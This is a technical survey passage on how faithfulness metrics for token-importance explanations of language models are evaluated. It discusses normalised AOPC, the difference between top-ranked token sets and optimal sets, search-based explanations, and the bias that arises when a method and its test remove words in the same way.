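Comparing the areas under two curves removes the need to choose a single k, but it can hide a point where the curves cross. In the GPT-2 results for German, the average win rate over the five retained shares is 57.0 percent for attention and 47.9 percent for gradients, so attention seems clearly better. But gradients do better at 10 percent, which is the relevant share for a user who wants a heat-map of the top 10 percent of words. The average also depends on which shares are included, and a plain average over 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent gives most of the weight to very small selections.

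Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use these areas in *Tracing the Evidence*. Their method, VTRACE, ranks the image patches and words given to a vision-language model. One test adds tokens back from the top of the ranking, which resembles the keep-only test, and another removes them from the top. The researchers generate one response for each item and measure the probability the model assigns to that response as the input changes, so every ranking method has the same target.

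On the MMStar benchmark, VTRACE has an area under the curve of 0.581 when adding tokens back, and the next best method has 0.554. These figures have no margin of error. Using a fixed response removes one source of noise from the comparison, but it also makes the result depend on a single sample of the model's possible responses. Repeating the test with two or three responses per item would show whether the 0.027 lead is stable.

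Pramanik and colleagues evaluate HETA with Soft-NS and Soft-NC, soft-erasure measures that Huang and Chan found to favour methods that assign higher importance scores overall. A method's lead on these measures therefore needs to be checked with every method keeping the same amount of text.

### Why curves from different models don't compare

An area depends on the model as well as on the ranking. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with two simple models, each of which adds up four features that all equal 1:

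f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

The coefficients are the true importance of each feature, so a ranking by coefficient is perfect for both models. Removing the most important features first lowers f₁ by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75, and lowers f₂ by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Removing the least important features first, the sufficiency order, gives average drops of 0.50 for f₁ and 0.35 for f₂, and here lower is better. The second model scores better on both tests only because it relies mostly on one feature.

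The way features combine has a similar effect. Edin and colleagues built one model in which either feature of a pair is enough and another in which both are necessary. The largest possible area was 0.60 for the first model and 0.925 for the second.

The largest possible area varies just as much between real models. On short restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, it was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so an area of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.

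Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the limits for that model and text:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

(The paper's equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, presumably by mistake, since the paper's algorithm subtracts the lowest.) For both f₁ and f₂, the perfect ranking now scores 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency.

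Finding the limits takes the most computation. For texts of up to 12 words, Edin and colleagues tried every removal order. For longer texts they used beam search, which builds orders one token at a time and keeps only the B best partial orders at each step. For a text of N tokens, this takes about B · N² runs of the model for each limit. With B = 5, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on a small BERT model. Models trained on AG News needed B = 1,000, perhaps because several words had to be removed before the prediction changed.

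They applied this to 12 classifiers and eight ways of scoring tokens. The table shows how closely the raw and rescaled scores agree when ranking the models and when ranking the scoring methods. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Dataset | Models, top tokens removed first | Models, bottom tokens removed first | Methods, top tokens removed first | Methods, bottom tokens removed first |
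|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Rescaling often changes which model looks best explained but seldom changes which scoring method looks best for a given model. This casts doubt on all eleven published studies that Edin and colleagues found comparing raw areas across models. GraphGhost's comparison of traced, attention-based and random selections is safer because it is made within each model. Its plots are not a safe basis for deciding whether the method explains Qwen3 better than Qwen2.5.

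Same-answer curves probably have the same problem. A model that needs one word to reach its answer will keep that answer at a smaller retained share than one that needs five, even if both rankings are perfect. For a 20-word question with B = 5, finding each limit would take about 2,000 runs, which is practical for short answers but slow when the model writes out a solution every time. Reporting the fidelity with nothing kept and with the full prompt repeated takes much less computation and puts two models on a similar scale, but it doesn't correct for how many words each one needs.

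### Testing the measures themselves

More questions and more random draws make a measurement more precise, but the measure may still prefer the wrong explanation. Chan and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, observed that faithfulness measures can disagree about the same explanations, and they proposed a way to choose between them. The diagnosticity of a measure F is

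D(F) = P( F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v )

where u and v are two explanations of the same prediction. A measure that always prefers the more faithful explanation scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

Testing a faithfulness measure requires knowing which explanation is more faithful without relying on the measures under test. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this for explanations in ordinary language by editing models to control what an answer depends on. If a model answers "No" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because it treats her as a singer, an explanation that mentions her singing is faithful, while one that cites her album sales is not. If an edit made the model treat her as a painter instead, the explanation about singing would become unfaithful, even though Rihanna really is a singer, and a good measure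 should give it a lower score. According to Basu and Chakraborty's summary of the results, no single measure works across all tasks.

Basu and Chakraborty's own check on ICE is weaker. They examined four reviews in which the gradient method had selected a word like "a" instead of the adjectives, and the win rate was 0 percent with both removal methods. Their examples of success are cases where both removal methods gave high win rates, which is circular because those win rates are the reason for calling the explanations faithful.

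A researcher could check the keep-only test more firmly by planting a cue. They could fine-tune a classifier to answer "positive" whenever a review contains the word "lantern", confirm that inserting the word changes its answers, and see whether rankings that put "lantern" first score higher on the test. But one strong cue is an easy case, and a measure could pass this check yet fail on questions like the one about limes. Arithmetic would therefore need a version in which the answer depends on two planted words together.

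*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) includes a similar check for measures of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. It applied several measures to two models whose order of faithfulness was already known from an outside criterion. Every measure showed a statistically significant difference between the models, but one put them in the wrong order. That measure blocks the model's attention to parts of the text and records how much the answer probabilities change.

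## Is the set of top-ranked tokens the best set of that size?

The keep-only test evaluates the set of tokens that the scores select, not each score directly, and the best individual tokens don't always make the best set.

Suppose the limes question repeats a fact: "Alyssa picked 25 limes. Mike picked 32 limes. Alyssa's 25 limes were ripe. How many limes did they pick in all?" The final sentence always stays, and a method scores the other three. Each sentence about Alyssa (A1 and A2) gets 0.9, and the sentence about Mike (B) gets 0.8. Keeping the top two leaves A1 and A2, and the model can't compute the sum without the 32. Keeping A1 and B would preserve the answer, 57.

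All three scores may be accurate. If a score measures how much a sentence helps by itself, A1 and A2 should get equal scores because they contain the same number. But A2 adds 0.9 without A1 and nothing with it, and a single score can't represent both values. Low fidelity can therefore come from the selection rule even when every score is right. If the text stated Alyssa's number five times, B would rank sixth, so such failures should be most common when only a small share of the input is kept.

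Scores based on deleting one piece at a time have the opposite problem. Deleting A1 changes nothing while A2 remains, so both score 0 and B comes first. This happens to give a good pair, but if the text repeated the 32 as well, every useful sentence would score 0. *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Write a story about a doctor and his patient." Removing "doctor" or "patient" hardly changes the story, because each word suggests the other, and "his" gets the highest score.

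Rescoring after each choice would fix the limes example, because once A1 is selected, A2 adds nothing and B comes next. It wouldn't help with two words that matter only together, since adding either one first gains nothing.

### Perfect scores for attention positions

Measuring how much harm the selection rule does requires error-free scores. Mirzanejad (2026) computed such scores for a related problem in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*. To save computation, some systems let a language model attend to only K earlier positions in a long text, usually the K with the highest scores. They then rescale the attention weights of the kept positions to sum to 1.

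The importance of position j is the exact change in the model's next-token probabilities when that position alone disappears:

dⱼ = KL( p_full ‖ p_without j )

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The scores and the loss of a kept set both use this divergence, and the loss is measured after removing every token outside the set.

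The ranking can fail even for a single attention head with four positions. With all four positions kept, the head outputs the weighted average of their values, 2.15.

| Position | Attention weight | Value | Output without it | Exact importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.69 | 0.0092 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −2.0 | 2.61 | 0.0054 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.44 | 0.0023 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.60 | 0.0137 |

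The ranking keeps positions 1 and 4, which raises the output to 3.07. Keeping positions 3 and 4 would have given 2.21, even though position 3 has the lowest importance. The ranked pair's loss is 133 times that of the best pair, and only one of the six possible pairs has a higher loss. Positions 1 and 4 both have values above 2.15, so removing either one matters, but keeping only those two makes the average too high, whereas position 3 balances position 4.

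The ratio of 133 reflects only a small difference in the output. The example has two possible next tokens, and the likelier one has a probability of 0.980 with all positions kept, 0.996 with the ranked pair and 0.982 with the best pair. Both pairs would pass a same-answer test. Mirzanejad also proves that the ratio can exceed any limit, but does so by bringing the best pair's loss towards zero while the ranked pair's loss stays near 0.028.

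Another proof is more relevant to rankings in general. Take four positions with equal weights and the values −2, 2, 1 and −1, which average 0. If the −2 is already selected, adding the 1 gives an average of −0.5 and adding the −1 gives −1.5, so the 1 is better because it brings the average closer to 0. If the 2 is already selected, the −1 is better. No fixed pair of scores can rank the 1 and the −1 correctly in both cases. The same reversal can occur for every K of 2 or more.

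### How often real attention heads show the effect

Mirzanejad tested SmolLM2-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-4B on 30 long prompts each, using two attention heads per prompt, one at a time. For each head, the pool of candidates was the 24 positions with the largest attention weights. That allows 10,626 sets of four, few enough to try them all. Headroom is the share of the ranked set's loss that the best set would avoid:

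headroom = 1 − L(best set) / L(ranked set)

| Model | Cases with at least 10% headroom | Median headroom | Median reduction in KL | Most probable next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 55 of 60 | 93% | 0.0004 | 1 of 60 |
| Gemma | 49 of 60 | 56% | 0.0002 | 2 of 60 |
| Qwen | 60 of 60 | 95% | 0.0025 | 1 of 60 |

Even with perfect scores, the top four positions were rarely close to the best four. But the losses were tiny, and the ranked set changed the most probable next token in only 4 of 180 cases. The size of the effect also depends on how many positions are kept. With two or three, Gemma had at least 10 percent headroom in only 49 of 120 cases.

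Better scores didn't reliably produce better sets. In a separate comparison on SmolLM2, the exact scores gave a lower loss than plain attention weights in 38 cases, the same loss in 34 and a higher loss in 48. Swapping one kept position for one outside the set usually helped more. Of the 164 ranked sets with at least 10 percent headroom, 157 improved by at least 10 percent after one such swap.

The experiments with K = 128 and K = 256 used prompts of 2,048 tokens and restricted all heads in the last three full-attention layers. Trying every set is impossible at this size, so these experiments compared simpler rules for choosing a set and did not measure headroom. Ranking by attention weight gave an average KL between 0.0003 and 0.0012, whereas keeping the most recent positions gave 0.036 to 0.26. Gemma was the only model where a score that also used the value vectors was clearly better than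 attention weight, lowering the average KL by 7 to 10 percent.

At K = 128, both rankings produced the same 24-token continuation on all 90 prompts, and 86 of these matched the model's unrestricted output. This agreement is weak evidence about answers, because 19 of SmolLM2's 30 outputs were empty and all of Qwen's contained a marker for written reasoning. In a smaller experiment with up to eight exchanges tried per case, at least one exchange lowered the loss in 39 of 72 cases. Ranked sets can evidently be improved at these budgets too, but they already stay very close to the full model.

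### From attention positions to prompts

Restricting attention to some positions does much less damage than cutting tokens from the prompt. In Mirzanejad's experiments, the model processes the whole text before the restriction applies. By then, other vectors may already contain information from the dropped positions, and the layers and heads outside the experiment still have access to every position.

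We therefore can't assume that losses would be as tiny in the keep-only test, but the argument about selection still applies, because deleting words also changes how the remaining ones combine. The selection rule may do more harm in a prompt, since a missing fact can't influence the answer any other way.

Two methods for explaining language models provide evidence that such interactions matter in real prompts. *SPEX* (2025) estimates the separate and joint effects of input features, for inputs with up to about 1,000 features. On long inputs, it reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20 percent better than methods that give each feature one score. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs a tenth as many model runs as *SPEX*, and the features it identified influenced the output over 20 percent more than those chosen by separate scores.

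*ProxySPEX* also reports that when a group of features has a joint effect, smaller groups within it usually have effects too. This favors rankings, because it means that tokens that are useless alone but vital together are probably less common than the worst case suggests. Redundancy is a bigger problem for rankings, because each copy of a fact can score highly by itself.

Research on prompt compression also suggests that the top-ranked tokens may not be the best set. In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024) calculated the lowest distortion any method could achieve at a given prompt length, and found that existing methods produced much more than this on artificial data. They also found it critical to take the question into account when shortening the text. Some of the gap must therefore come from scores that ignore the question, and the comparison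 doesn't show how much comes from the selection rule.

### FrugalPrompt's bound on the loss

Raiyan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to trust top-ranked selections. Let f(D) be the increase in the model's loss after deleting a set D of q tokens, and let sᵢ be the score of token i. They prove that

f(D) ≤ C · Σ_{i∈D} sᵢ + (γ/2) · q(q − 1)

where C and γ are constants for the task. The proof relies on two assumptions. One is that deleting token i alone does harm of at most C · sᵢ. The other is that deleting any two tokens together does at most γ more harm than their separate deletions would suggest, whatever else is already missing.

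The proof works by deleting the tokens one at a time. The first adds at most its own harm, the second at most its own harm plus γ, the third at most its own harm plus 2γ, and so on. The γ terms add up to γ · (0 + 1 + … + (q − 1)) = (γ/2) · q(q − 1).

This term grows quickly, from 190γ for 20 deleted tokens to 1,225γ for 50. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, it can't exceed 1, so the bound for 20 deletions stops being informative once γ reaches about 0.005.

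A single redundant fact makes γ far larger than that. In the limes example, deleting A1 or A2 alone does no harm, but deleting both changes the answer. The extra harm is 1, so γ must be at least 1. Since γ applies to the whole task, one such text raises the bound for 20 deletions to at least 190.

The interaction term is also the same for every set of q tokens. The bound is therefore always lowest when the deleted tokens have the lowest scores, so it favours the top-ranked set even in texts where that set fails.

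The assumption about single tokens is a bigger problem for a test of faithfulness, because it takes for granted much of what the test is meant to check. Raiyan and colleagues call it "essentially true" but don't measure C. If every score is positive and the loss has an upper limit, a large enough C will satisfy the assumption for any scores, including random ones, so the assumption meaningfully constrains the scores only if C is small. For example, if each token of a 100-token prompt has a score of 0.01, C = 100 is enough for a loss between 0 and 1.

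DecompX's negative scores raise a different problem, because with a positive C the assumption requires that deleting a token with a negative score reduces the loss. That may be true of many such tokens, but it needs to be checked. Raiyan and colleagues list as a limitation that a token's score may not match its causal importance.

### Searching for the set directly

If ranking can miss the best set, a tester could search for that set directly, but trying every set is feasible only for very short texts. A 20-word question has 38,760 sets of six words, while a 100-token prompt has about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of 20 tokens.

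Chang and colleagues make the search manageable by improving one set of tokens through swaps. They start by masking the k tokens with the largest gradients, then repeatedly swap a masked token for an unmasked one, keeping each swap that makes the original response less probable. This selects tokens by the effect of removing them. To suit the keep-only test, the method could instead mask everything outside the selection and look for swaps that keep the original response probable.

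The search's results look much better on the quantity it optimizes than on other measures. For news items with LLaMA-2, masking three random tokens left 94 percent of the original response's probability. Masking the three chosen by the integrated gradients method left 82 percent, and masking the three found by search left 60 percent. The search's reduction beyond random masking was 2.7 times that of integrated gradients. But when Chang and colleagues let the model write a new response and compared its meaning with the original, the search's advantage over random masking was only 1.4 times that of integrated gradients.

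Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, apply the idea to the standard measures. They call a measure solvable if a program can search for the explanation that scores best on it. Their program uses beam search to build the word order that maximizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each averaged over every number of words from none to all. They tested it on short film-review sentences with a RoBERTa classifier. Occlusion scores a word by the effect of deleting only that word.

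| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Gradient size | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |

These figures suggest how far ranking words by separate scores falls short of the search on simple texts. In sufficiency, the measure closest to the keep-only test, occlusion achieves 90 percent of the search's improvement over random order, and LIME achieves 93 percent. In comprehensiveness, occlusion achieves only 56 percent. This is expected for reviews with redundant cues, like "loved" and "wonderful" in the earlier example.

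The true best sets could be somewhat better than the table suggests. Beam search isn't guaranteed to find the optimum, and it optimized both measures together. It also returns a single order, so its best three words must include its best two, a restriction that a separate search for each size would avoid. Film-review sentences are also an easy case. The gap could be larger for arithmetic questions, where the answer depends on several numbers together.

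### The best explanation or a purchased score?

Zhou and Shah ask why anyone should use a different explanation if the measure represents quality and a search can optimize it. In their experiment, the simplest version of the search beat LIME on both measures in less than a tenth of the time, so computing time was not an objection to using the search.

They also looked for signs that the search had merely exploited the measure. The search needed to remove the smallest share of words to change the prediction, 25.2 percent compared with 28.1 percent for LIME. Its scores also held up when they added random noise to the ranking, which suggests that the scores didn't depend on a precise and accidental order. But both checks delete words, so they can't detect a weakness that all deletion tests share.

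Zhou and Shah also ran more independent experiments with planted cues. They replaced the reviews' labels with random ones, added words that revealed the new labels, and trained a classifier on the modified reviews. They then measured how many of the planted words each method ranked at the top.

| Planted cue | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word, both labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
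| Single word, one label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Sentence, both labels | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Sentence, one label | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Replaced words, both labels | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Replaced words, one label | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

SHAP averages a word's effect over many partial versions of the text. The search is best or tied for best in three of the six rows, so it still does well but no longer dominates. In the third row it does worse than gradient size, which was the weakest real method in the previous table, though on a different classifier. Zhou and Shah's explanation for the weaker results is that deleting a cue for one label doesn't create a cue for the other.

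This supports a less favourable reading, that a method can score highly without insight into the model. Suppose that only one in a thousand sets of six words preserves the answer to a 20-word question by accident. A random ranking would have a 0.1 percent chance of selecting one of them. But about 39 such sets would exist, and a thorough search could return any of them with a fidelity of 1. The search for sufficient input subsets described earlier carries the same risk, as do the searches that Hase and colleagues run for explanations with good sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

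The search finds words that are enough for the model when the rest are missing, and it often does this better than a ranking. But because it chose those words by checking their fidelity, their high fidelity is not evidence that the model used them on the full prompt.

The searched set is more useful for estimating the best result possible at that size than as a competing method. Suppose a ranking preserves 60 percent of the answers. If a search finds successful sets of the same size for 65 percent, a better selection rule could add little. If the search reaches 95 percent, the ranking is missing many sets that work, though some of them may trigger the answer by accident.

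A check that takes less computation is to try every exchange of one kept word for one removed word in a prompt, as Mirzanejad does for attention positions. With six of 20 words kept, there are 84 such exchanges. If replacing a second "25" with "32" restored the answer, that would point to redundancy. If adding "and" restored it, that would suggest an accident or broken text. Trying 84 exchanges on random selections as well would show how often that many attempts succeed by luck.

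### When the method and the test remove words in the same way

A method can gain some of the same advantage without search if it computes its scores the same way the test does. Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion gets the best possible result on a test of whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the prediction, because occlusion has already tried every deletion the test could make. Occlusion never tries combinations of words, so the advantage shrinks when the test removes many words.

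*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) shows that this kind of overlap had produced a misleading result in earlier work. Input marginalization scores a word by replacing it with words suggested by BERT and averaging the effect. Its developers had reported that it beat simpler methods in a test that also replaced words with BERT's suggestions. The table gives the area under the classifier's probability curve as up to 20 percent of the words are removed, so lower is better.

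| Dataset and test | Scores from BERT replacement | Scores from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words replaced by BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| SST-2, words deleted | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI, words replaced by BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method wins when the test matches it. Pham and colleagues add that the same bias exists in principle for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

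Replacement scores also miss the importance of redundant words, which can be predicted from the rest of the input. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997 when that word is missing. The replacement is therefore nearly always "hot" again, and the word's score is close to zero whatever the classifier does. The score stayed close to zero when Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's final layer random weights.

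In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that a removal test is itself a method for measuring importance, so using it to evaluate another method shows only how similar the two are. They could make any of three methods do best by changing the test. Deletion scores did best when the test deleted words, and input marginalization did best when the test replaced them. HEDGE, which scores a stretch of text by replacing everything else with an empty padding token, came last in all four of these comparisons but did best when the test padded the unimportant words instead.

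That last change altered both how words were removed and which ones. The first four comparisons removed the important words, while the padding test kept them, so HEDGE may just be better at finding words that are sufficient. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare methods. Their results don't require so broad a conclusion, since deletion scores beat HEDGE whether the test deleted the important words or replaced them.

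For prompts, the overlap matters most when deletion-based scores are compared with attention or gradients in a test that deletes words. As noted earlier, AT2 has a similar advantage. Neither GraphGhost's traces nor its attention baseline uses deletion to choose tokens, so this bias can't explain the gap between them. When only some of the methods use deletion, the tester should run the comparison with at least one removal method that none of them used to compute its scores.
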